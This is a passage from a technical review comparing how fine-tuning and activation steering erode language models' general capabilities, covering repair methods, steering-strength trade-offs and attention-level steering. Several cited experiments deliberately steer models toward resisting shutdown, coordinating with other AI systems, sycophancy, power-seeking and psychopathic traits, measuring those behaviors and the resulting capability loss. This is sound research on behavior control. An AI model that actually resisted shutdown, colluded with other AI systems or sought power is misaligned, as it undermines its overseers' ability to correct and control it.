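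The base model wrote the responses used for retraining, so they may have moved the damaged copies back toward its general way of reasoning as well as restoring the format. But 640 chat responses could hardly have taught competition mathematics from scratch, so suppression remains the best explanation. It is uncertain how far this applies to full fine-tuning, where the base weights also change and recovery might take longer.

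Even though the damaged model can recover quickly, it still gets the problems wrong until a developer retrains it, and the simple prompts Sheikh tried restored only part of its accuracy. Preventing the damage may be easier. When 6.25% of each batch in a gentler round of instruction training came from the original solutions, the drilled copy's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1.

Repetition might also help explain the safety tax. According to Sheikh, the s1 recipe trains on its small set of solutions five times, and the LIMO recipe fifteen times. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B lost more on GPQA after SafeChain training than a DeepSeek model. If repetition left their reasoning easy to suppress, a short training run on the reasoning format should recover much of it.

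### How hidden knowledge erodes

Palit and colleagues explain how fine-tuning can hide a fact without erasing it. Questions that share a template, such as those about people's hometowns, produce similar activations. Early training on new facts therefore pushes the activations for old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. Suppose the model scores the correct old answer, Boston, at 5 and a new answer at 3. A shared shift that adds 4 to all the new answers raises the wrong one to 7, so the model outputs it instead of Boston. Subtracting the shift makes Boston the top answer again.

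Training also changes each old fact slightly in its own way, and subtracting a shared shift cannot undo these changes as they accumulate. In a transformer trained on synthetic biographies, recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly returned as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Removing the shared shift eliminated the collapse but not the later decline.

The researchers saw the same three phases when they trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on facts about invented people. When they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, recall of old facts did not return by itself. Removing the strongest singular direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts after either kind of training, but also reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

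In experiments by Luo and colleagues, grammar models lost their internal representations long after their output had changed. Weight decay made this loss happen sooner, while a penalty that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. A suppressed skill may therefore become harder to recover the longer training continues.

### Repairing the weight update

Some methods repair a fine-tuned model by using the original one. They can be useful, but they are poor tests of whether a skill was suppressed, because the restored skill may come from the original model and not from anything left in the fine-tuned one.

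Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, assume that a full fine-tuning update consists of a few strong directions that carry the new task and many weak ones that are mostly noise from training. Their method, DG-Hard, removes the weak directions, whereas shrinking intruder dimensions targets strong ones. It needs no data and treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the update.
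2. Compute the update's singular values and find their median.
3. Set a cutoff, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Remove every direction below the cutoff and add what remains to the original matrix.

If the median is 0.01, the cutoff is about 0.029, so the method keeps a direction with strength 0.05 and removes one with strength 0.02. The cutoff comes from random-matrix theory, which gives the largest singular value that pure noise of a given level should produce. The best cutoff for removing noise is somewhat higher than that value.

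Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven question-answering and language tasks, none of them a narrow behavior. Of 126 results on other benchmarks, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least three points. For each method, the table gives the average share of those losses it reversed or avoided, the share of those gains it kept, and its score on the trained task relative to full fine-tuning, all as percentages.

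| Method | Losses recovered | Other gains kept | Trained task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Weight averaging | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Training with LoRA instead | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |

DG-Hard's main advantage over weight averaging is that it keeps more of the gains from fine-tuning. Averaging reversed the losses nearly as well. In the worst case, medical training cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard recovered 87.6% of that loss while averaging recovered 92.3%. Because averaging shrinks strong and weak directions equally, the recovery does not establish that noise in the weak directions caused the damage. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest direction, so the harmful part of an update probably differs between kinds of training.

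DG-Hard also affected behavior, changing how often models refused harmful requests. Medical training had lowered Llama's refusal rate from 87.5% to 79.0%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. In Qwen, the same training had raised the rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, below the original rate. A developer who had deliberately trained a refusal pattern would need to check that it survived the repair.

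The method should do almost nothing to a LoRA adapter. A rank-16 update to a matrix with 4,096 directions has at least 4,080 singular values of zero, so the median and the cutoff are also zero.

### Adding a correction while the model runs

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and add a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. It reads the model's activations and computes a correction, c, to the final activations, h:

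h′ = h + λ(x)c.

Training pushes the gate λ(x) toward 1 when the prompt x is general, which applies the correction, and toward 0 when x comes from the fine-tuned domain, which leaves the model's answer unchanged.

A second network generates the side network's weights, so a developer does not have to train a new side network for each fine-tuned model. The second network's input is a "fingerprint", the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on 150 general prompts. The researchers trained the second network on models from nine domains and tested it on LoRA models from three others: legal clauses, voice commands and reading comprehension.

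The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' domain performance. Judging by the published scores, the unrepaired models were already at about 82% of the original average. Recovery was also weaker on tests that require a written answer, which the overall figure doesn't show. This table gives averages across the three test domains, in percent.

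| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| MBPP | 63.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 8.9 | 22.9 |

The repaired Llama models scored only about half as high as the original on all three tests, but the repaired models did better than the originals on several multiple-choice tests. The side networks had learned from labeled general examples, so some of the improvement is probably new learning rather than recovery.

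The correction might also remove a persona's voice, because the gate applies the correction to general prompts, which a model with a sea captain persona is supposed to answer in character.

### Letting the original model write the answer

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses both the fine-tuned model and the original model for every request. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then writes the final response, given the request, the first answer and an instruction to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

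They tested 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models in mathematics, coding and nutrition, which are domains. Before the remedy, fine-tuning had lowered general capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. The combined system recovered 94.2% of that loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. Some of the results, in percent, are:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
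| Mathematics models: AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics models: IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding models: LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding models: IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrition models: recognizing requests not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Nutrition models: answering in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

A control shows that the original model supplied the missing skills. When the fine-tuned nutrition models reviewed their own answers under the same instructions, they recognized only 17.9% of requests that were not about food. This review did not restore the skill, though brief retraining might have.

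The method works without access to either model's weights, but the developer has to run two models for every response. It may also be unnecessary for a persona. The original model would have to copy the captain's voice from a single sample answer, and a model that can do that might also be able to play the captain from a written description without fine-tuning.

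## What activation steering costs while it is switched on

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so switching it off restores the model's original abilities. While steering is on, the model may do worse at arithmetic or stray from the question. How much worse it does depends on how strong the steering is and which tokens the developer applies it to.

### Contrastive activation addition

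Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a widely used way to build a steering vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. For sycophancy, one answer might agree with a user's mistaken opinion and the other might correct it. Building the vector takes three steps:

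1. Write out each question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once with the letter of the other answer.
2. Run the model on both versions and record one layer's activations at that final letter.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over all N questions.

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ comes from the version of question i that shows the behavior, and hᵢ⁻ comes from the version that does not. The subtraction removes much of what the two versions share, such as the subject of the question. If the answer that shows the behavior is A about as often as B, the effect of the letters also averages out.

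To steer the model, the developer adds m·v to that layer's activations at every position after the user's prompt, so a greeting and the digits of a calculation get the same vector. Fine-tuning could in principle teach the model to change its greetings without changing its calculations.

Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 570 MMLU questions, each reduced to two options. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions gave it between 0.57 and 0.65. Guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Stronger steering also made the model's writing worse. The researchers suggested that steering fewer tokens might allow a better trade-off.

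### How the cost grows with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the cost of a mean-difference vector in a simplified language model. For small strengths, the loss on ordinary text rises by about

½Vm².

V depends on the ratio of each token's probability after text that shows the behavior to its probability after text that doesn't. It is the variance of the logarithm of that ratio over the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts. If every plausible next token has the same ratio, steering changes all their scores equally and their probabilities stay the same. If "Aye" and "Yes" are both plausible, a sea captain vector will move probability from "Yes" to "Aye".

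Doubling a small strength should therefore quadruple the increase in loss. The formula has no term proportional to m because the theory assumes that the model already predicts its training text perfectly, much as the quadratic estimate for fine-tuning assumes that training starts at a minimum of the loss. In tests on eleven models, loss on web text rose quadratically at strengths near zero and leveled off at high strengths, where the added vector outweighs the original activations and the output hardly depends on the prompt.

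Increasing the steering strength can eventually weaken the intended behavior. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including pirate speech and personality traits. For most behaviors, ratings of the trait peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell. The answers' coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range as strength increased.

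*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew as the target behavior became stronger. Any method that produced a stronger behavior than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. Weak steering improved some unrelated scores, which is compatible with the theory because average loss can rise without every skill declining.

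Side effects were often worse in languages other than English. With a mean-difference vector in the smaller Gemma model, the behavior was about as strong on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. But the responses' relevance to the instruction fell by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 2 in those languages, compared with 0.27 in English. The cause of such damage may depend on the kind of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the loss from steering inside the attention mechanism to changes in which tokens the model attends to.

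### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

If stronger steering causes a greater loss of general capabilities, a developer can decide how much loss is acceptable and choose the strength that gives the largest effect within that limit. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested this approach with CAA on four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, resisting shutdown, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj steered each model toward and away from each behavior, which gave 56 combinations.

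For each behavior, Raj first chose a layer based only on how steering there affected the behavior, measured as the probability of the matching answer to two-option questions. At that layer, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Raj allowed a strength only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three tests. The limits were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed the strength at the allowed value with the largest effect on the behavior, or left the model unsteered if no strength qualified.

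Finally, Raj tested the frozen settings on new questions. A setting passed if it still clearly changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on all three capability tests.

| Allowed loss | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Held up on new questions | Share of nonzero settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The 1-point limit was even harder to meet than the 37.5% suggests, because 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength even without the limit. Only 16% of all combinations had a usable strength that met it. Relaxing the limit to 3 points helped a great deal, but relaxing it further to 5 points added little.

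At the 1-point limit, the behavior held up in 23 of the 24 settings, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than lost capability. If steering changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is more than a point below zero, so the setting fails. But choosing the most effective strength that passes favors strengths that passed by luck.

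The effect on behavior depended on the vector's direction. Averaged over all distinct nonzero settings, steering moved the probability of the matching answer by 12 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors had almost no effect, whether they matched the steering vector in length or in how much they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

Settings that passed the three protected tests could still harm other skills. Raj evaluated the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tests that had played no part in the selection. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so most individual results are uncertain, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity rose more in settings where the added vector was larger relative to the model's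 activations.

Some of these settings also failed to produce the behavior in ordinary writing. A grading model rated answers to 24 open-ended prompts per behavior from 0 to 4. Steering toward sycophancy raised the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering away from it lowered the score to 1.35. But steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. Llama 3.1 also produced some responses that never ended. A developer who chose a refusal vector by its multiple-choice results could therefore lose general capability for little or no extra refusal.

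### Capability loss at equal behavioral effect

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the cost of steering at a set amount of behavior instead of a set strength. They wanted to know whether steering costs more in models whose weights are stored at lower precision. For each model, they increased the strength and recorded how much the sentiment of its writing changed. They then found the strength m* that produced half of the largest change and calculated

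cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at m*.

On 200 GSM8K problems with written solutions, sentiment steering lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by between 2 and 5 points at full precision. With the weights stored in 8 bits, the drop was about one point smaller on average across the three models, which is within the margin of error. The result for 4-bit storage was inconclusive, although 4-bit storage lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18 points even without steering.

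The method limits how large the reported loss can be. If steering to half of the maximum effect lowered the score by 10 points or more at full precision, the researchers reduced the target to 40% of the maximum, and then to 30%. They did this in a minority of the Llama and Mistral runs, so steering to half of the maximum effect must sometimes have caused a larger loss than the averages suggest. The larger loss Raj reported on the same benchmark may also reflect stronger settings, since Raj chose the largest effect that the protected tests allowed.

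Bhandari and Wade had planned to measure the loss of capability with MMLU but found that it could not detect the loss. Their steering changed only the newest token's activations at each step, and the model answers each question in their MMLU test in a single step, so steering acted only once. Accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered all positions, including those in the question, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

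Steering has many more chances to cause a mistake in a written solution than in a one-token answer. Suppose it raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 0.2% per token. The accuracy of a one-token answer falls by 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of completing a 200-token solution without a fatal error falls from 82% to 67%. This might explain why Raj's settings passed two multiple-choice tests but did badly on GSM8K.

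MMLU can reveal the loss if the model has to write out its reasoning. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested this with a commercial tool that steers by adjusting interpretable features inside the model, a different method from CAA. Averaged over 14 behaviors, accuracy on 171 MMLU questions fell from 64% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 86% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Steering toward humor cut the smaller model's accuracy to 32%, while steering toward concise answers lowered it only to 61%. Some of the loss came from responses that did not give an answer in the required format.

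Steering more positions can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered all tokens in Llama-3.3-70B and found that MMLU was the most sensitive of three benchmarks. Steering toward honesty with one method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, because the method also changed text that needed no correction.

Steering can also damage responses suddenly as its strength increases. Bhandari and Wade built another vector from wordy and terse answers and used it to change the length of responses. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B as well as the three other models. They could shorten responses by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before stronger steering produced empty ones. Lengthening worked more gradually but eventually led to text that did not stop. Steering worked reliably on Qwen at strengths up to 40 in either direction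 but on Mistral only up to 4, so a setting copied from one model could break another.

This collapse also spoiled the equal-effect measurement. Because an empty response counted as the largest change in length, "half of the maximum effect" could mean halfway to an empty response. The researchers had to exclude steering strengths at which more than 10% of responses failed. A developer who steers a model toward a terse persona should track failed responses separately from average length.

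### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tried the narrower approach suggested by the original CAA researchers, steering only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five target behaviors: safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a final answer. This often kept much of the behavior that full steering produced, with less loss on MMLU-Pro or competition mathematics, but full steering gave stronger control in some cases.

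In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin its response with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering. Steering at the start also influenced the format of answers that came after long reasoning. Any harm from steering may therefore continue after a developer switches it off, because the altered activations and the words already written can still influence the rest of the response, though neither carries over to a new conversation.

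Zhu and Zhu did not test whether a voice set by the first few tokens lasts through a long conversation. A sea captain persona might fade after a few paragraphs, and steering the start of every reply to maintain it would bring back some of the capability loss.

### Comparing steering with training

These experiments change the strength of steering while keeping the weights and test questions fixed, so they can show how much loss steering causes and the strength at which a model breaks down. They don't test whether training the same behavior would have caused a larger loss. The 2 to 5 points lost on GSM8K under sentiment steering aren't directly comparable to the 23 points that Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek model lost after warmth training, because the models and behaviors differ, and half of a steering vector's maximum effect on sentiment has no known equivalent on a five-point empathy scale.

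Raj's procedure also discards any setting that lowers scores on the protected tests too much, so the chosen settings were certain to show small losses on those tests when Raj selected them. A developer could filter LoRA models in the same way, by scaling a finished adapter up or down and keeping only the strengths that lose less than 3 points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A fair comparison would have to put both methods through the same selection, match them on the behavior in free writing, and then test skills that weren't used in the selection.

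## Steering and fine-tuning compared at equal behavioral effect

Weak steering and light fine-tuning both cost little because they produce little of the behavior. To find out which method costs less, an experiment has to bring both to the same amount of the behavior and then compare the model's other skills. This extends the learning-forgetting curve to steering:

1. Choose a behavior score, such as a grader's rating of the captain's voice in free writing, and fix a target.
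2. Steer the original model at a range of strengths, measuring the behavior and general capabilities at each one.
3. Fine-tune a copy at a suitable learning rate and take the same measurements at several checkpoints, or with the finished adapter scaled up and down.
4. Find where each method reaches the target, interpolating between neighboring settings if necessary, and compare capabilities there.

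Suppose two steering strengths give captain ratings of 2.0 and 2.4, with GSM8K scores of 70% and 58%. Two LoRA checkpoints give ratings of 2.1 and 2.5, with scores of 69% and 61%. At a rating of 2.3, linear interpolation gives a score of 61% for steering and 65% for LoRA. LoRA therefore lowers the GSM8K score less at that rating, even though a steering run had the highest score of the four.

Comparing steering with LoRA requires a fixed target score, well away from the point where the model breaks down. Bhandari and Wade instead set their target as a fraction of steering's largest effect, but half of one method's maximum may be a much stronger effect than half of the other's. When they steered response length, the average loss on GSM8K was 8 points if fewer than 5% of responses failed near the target, and 53 points if at least 30% did.

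The behavior score should also cover the answers used to test capability. Otherwise, fine-tuning will seem to reduce capability very little if the model stops using the captain's voice when it does arithmetic.

### A shared formula for steering and LoRA

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of a single weight matrix into one formula. A layer turns its input h into Wh + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. All three methods change this to

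(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

Steering changes only the bias, adding the same m·v for every input. LoRA changes only the weights, so the term it adds, m·BAh, depends on the input h. Fine-tuning the matrix directly can change both the weights and the bias. Researchers can scale a trained update with the multiplier m, just as they scale a steering vector.

A rank-1 adapter is a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. Its matrix A turns the input into a single number, which scales a fixed direction given by matrix B. If A gives 1 for a request to tell a story and 0.1 for an arithmetic question, the adapter changes the activations a tenth as much for the arithmetic question, whereas an ordinary steering vector, whose strength is fixed, changes both equally.

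So LoRA can in principle preserve old skills while steering cannot, at least when the developer steers every token. But fine-tuning on persona dialogues doesn't train A to output a small number for arithmetic unless the training data include some arithmetic. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about rank-1 adapters in diffusion models, which generate images. In its experiments, LoRA adapters showed no detectable advantage over steering vectors of the same total size.

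Steering can also gain this flexibility. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) presents a method that learns from examples how to adjust the steering to the context, and compares it with rank-1 LoRA on 11 tasks. Both methods use rank-1 updates, so they are similar in size, but their behavioral effects may still differ.

### Preference and utility

To compare the methods at different strengths, Xu and colleagues used prompts with two prepared answers. For a restaurant review, one answer might praise the food and the other complain about it. Call the answer that shows the wanted behavior A₊ and the other A₋. Their losses, L₊ and L₋, are the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them. The preference log-odds are

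log(P(A₊)/P(A₋)) = L₋ − L₊.

The utility log-odds use the total probability of the two answers, U = P(A₊) + P(A₋):

log(U/(1 − U)).

To give a particular kind of answer, a model must be able to write a valid answer, which has probability U, and must also prefer that kind. Xu and colleagues assume that these are independent, so the probability of each answer is U times the preference for it. Since the two preferences add up to 1, the two answers' probabilities add up to U.

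Suppose the model gives A₊ a probability of 0.06 and A₋ a probability of 0.02. Preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is log(0.08/0.92), or −2.4. Steering then lowers the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, which raises preference to 3.4 and lowers utility to −3.4. The model now strongly favors praise but is less likely to write either review.

This utility is the probability of two particular texts, not a measure of general capability. It will fall if a model writes an equally good review in other words, but it may stay the same if a model can no longer do long division.

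Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models, using data on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from an existing benchmark. They applied steering, LoRA and direct weight updates, each at a single layer, and all three produced curves with similar shapes. Preference rose roughly in a straight line as m moved away from zero, then leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, stayed close to its peak over a narrow range, then declined and leveled off. Sometimes a small change in m raised utility slightly.

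Their explanation is that a model's activations normally stay in a limited region that its later layers can interpret, and that a strong push moves them outside it. They describe the effect with a validity factor between 0 and 1:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/K)^(−p)

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + c

utility = β′·D(m) + c′

The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and those in D differ between positive and negative m. With m₀ = 0, K = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. If α = 1 and β = c = 0, preference at the same three values of m is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Past a certain strength, the model loses validity faster than it gains preference. This would explain why Bas and Novak's trait ratings peaked and then fell.

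The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But formulas with up to nine adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The curves support the narrower conclusion that with LoRA, too, scaling up the update strengthens the behavior but reduces general capabilities.

### Combined scores in written answers

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning in their 2023 work on CAA and reported that steering could shift behavior further even in a fine-tuned model. They compared the size of the behavioral effect, not the loss of other skills at equal effect.

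Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *AXBENCH*, the benchmark that supplied Xu and colleagues' ten concepts. A model has to work a concept, such as baseball, into its answer to an unrelated request. A grading model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the request. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and most steering methods did worse than both.

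This ranking does not compare methods at equal behavior, because answers that express the concept to different degrees can get the same combined score. An answer rated 2 for the concept, 1 for following the request and 2 for fluency scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½), or 1.5. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the others also scores 1.5, although it follows the request better and expresses the concept less. The benchmark can therefore identify the method with the best overall compromise, but not how much each method reduces fluency and the ability to follow requests at a given level of behavior.

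The choice of steering strength can also affect the ranking. Wu and colleagues had steered with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features that a developer can turn up, and had used one strength for all features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose a strength for each feature and used labeled text to identify the concept it represented. Steering then came close to LoRA's combined score, though still below prompting. They took LoRA's score from the original benchmark instead of training adapters on their own concepts, so the two scores come from different tests.

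Xu and colleagues' results on the ten concepts allow a closer comparison because the concept ratings appear separately. They trained both LoRA adapters and steering vectors with SFT, with an existing preference-based objective called RePS, and with their own objective, SPLIT. SPLIT keeps both prepared answers probable while widening the gap between them:

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)).

The last term becomes zero once the preference log-odds reach θ, so training no longer favors a stronger preference. All scores in the table run from 0 to 2.

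| Model | Objective | LoRA: concept | LoRA: combined | Steering: concept | Steering: combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | SFT | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Gemma | RePS | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Gemma | SPLIT | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Qwen | SFT | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Qwen | RePS | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| Qwen | SPLIT | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

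In all three Gemma rows and the last Qwen row, the concept ratings differ by less than 0.1, and so do the combined scores. With only 80 test prompts, differences this small mean little. In the other two Qwen rows, steering did better on both measures. How researchers obtained the vector mattered more than whether they used a vector or an adapter. A simple mean-difference vector had a combined score of only 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen.

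The adapters were small, each in one matrix of one layer and trained on 64 examples per concept, whereas developers usually adapt many matrices in every layer. The ratings also don't cover arithmetic, code or factual knowledge. The result is therefore evidence that LoRA and trained steering vectors can insert a concept about equally well, with similar damage to the rest of the answer.

Xu and colleagues also found that different measures of behavior can disagree widely. A LoRA adapter trained with a version of DPO raised Gemma's accuracy at classifying psychopathic traits from 50% to 99%, but left its power-seeking score on open-ended questions unchanged at 1.87 out of 4. A mean-difference vector raised accuracy only to 53%, but raised the power-seeking score to 2.95. The two tests concern different traits, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, if two methods are matched on multiple-choice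 answers, one could produce the behavior strongly in writing and the other not at all.

### How steering diverts attention

*Don't Lose Focus* compares how steering and LoRA affect general capabilities, and proposes a way to steer with less capability loss. It concerns steering inside the attention mechanism, where each attention head computes a query vector, q, for the current token and a key vector, kⱼ, for each token j it can attend to. The score for token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in q. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head draws most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights.

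Query steering adds λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ is its strength. This changes token j's attention score by λr·kⱼ/√d, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key dimension. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged, so steering affects attention only through differences between keys. Suppose two tokens score 2 and 0, which gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. Adding 2 to both scores keeps those percentages the same, but adding 2 only to the second gives each token 50%.

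On general tasks, the model put 80% of its attention on fewer than 30 of the about 250 tokens in a text. *Don't Lose Focus* calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail. In one arithmetic problem, a pizza delivery cost $15, but Llama-3.1-8B, when steered toward power-seeking, replied that the cost of the pizza had not been provided.

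An obvious remedy is to remove from r every direction in which the keys vary much. That prevents the damage but also most of the behavior. Removing directions that held only 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA. The proposed method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), removes fewer directions:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 general examples and identify each head's focus and tail tokens.
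2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys to get differences δ, and compute the matrix S = E[δδᵀ].
3. Take the strongest directions of S, enough to hold 90% of its total, as the columns of U.
4. Find the 20% of heads for which rᵀSr/|r|² is largest. In these heads, replace r with (I − UUᵀ)r. Leave r unchanged in the others.

If the focus and tail keys differ along (1, 0), a vector r = (1, 2) becomes (0, 2). It keeps 89% of its length but no longer favors tail tokens over focus tokens. It can still shift attention among the focus tokens, which may be how the behavior survives. Steps 2 to 4 resemble the LoRA variants that keep an adapter out of directions used by old inputs. SKOP also depends on the sample it is given. Average capability was 55.5% with the mixed sample of mathematics, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading, and 42.7% with reading passages alone, compared with 26.6% for plain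 query steering.

The paper's best-matched result compares SKOP with plain query steering on the same 100 GSM8K questions, rating power-seeking in the arithmetic answers themselves. With plain steering, the model scored 2.50 for power-seeking and solved 53% of the problems. With SKOP, it scored 2.43 and solved 70%. Without steering, it scored 1.15 and solved 75%. The model wrongly claimed missing information in 11% of answers with plain steering and 1% with SKOP.

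Another control shows that SKOP does not work just by weakening the vector. Shortening the plain vectors in the same heads to their length under SKOP gave almost the same TruthfulQA score (64.5, against 64.1 for SKOP). But average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

Steering harmed retrieval more when prompts were longer. The researchers steered Llama to put its whole response in quotation marks while retrieving a fact hidden in a long text. With 1,000 tokens of text, the model retrieved the fact 99.5% of the time under plain query steering. With 16,000 tokens, the rate was 72.6%, compared with 88.2% for SKOP and 97.8% without steering. A developer who tests a steered model only on short questions could miss this loss.

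### SKOP, plain steering and LoRA

The main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and truthful answers on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o rated the first three from 1 to 4. The capability tests were ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The table averages the published ratings over the three rated behaviors and the published capability scores, in percent, over the four tests. SADI is a steering method that adapts to the input.

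| Method | Llama: behavior | Llama: capability | Gemma: behavior | Gemma: capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 59.6 | 1.58 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 34.2 | 1.95 | 33.9 |
| CAA | 2.46 | 20.3 | 2.38 | 21.7 |
| Plain query steering | 2.61 | 26.6 | 2.15 | 24.8 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 45.4 | 2.13 | 41.8 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 55.5 | 2.30 | 50.0 |

In both models, SKOP and SADI produced more of the behavior than LoRA and preserved more capability. If strengthening this particular LoRA adapter would reduce capability further, as strengthening usually does, then SKOP and SADI would also outperform it at equal behavioral effect.

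CAA and LoRA are harder to rank. In Llama, CAA produced more of the behavior but left less capability, and the researchers had chosen each steering strength to maximize the behavior. Weaker steering would have reduced capability less. If behavior and capability both change in proportion to strength, CAA would retain about 31% at LoRA's behavior level, slightly below LoRA's 34.2%. If the capability loss instead grows with the square of the strength, CAA would retain about 38%, more than LoRA. Only measurements at intermediate strengths could show which method retains more capability at the same behavior level.

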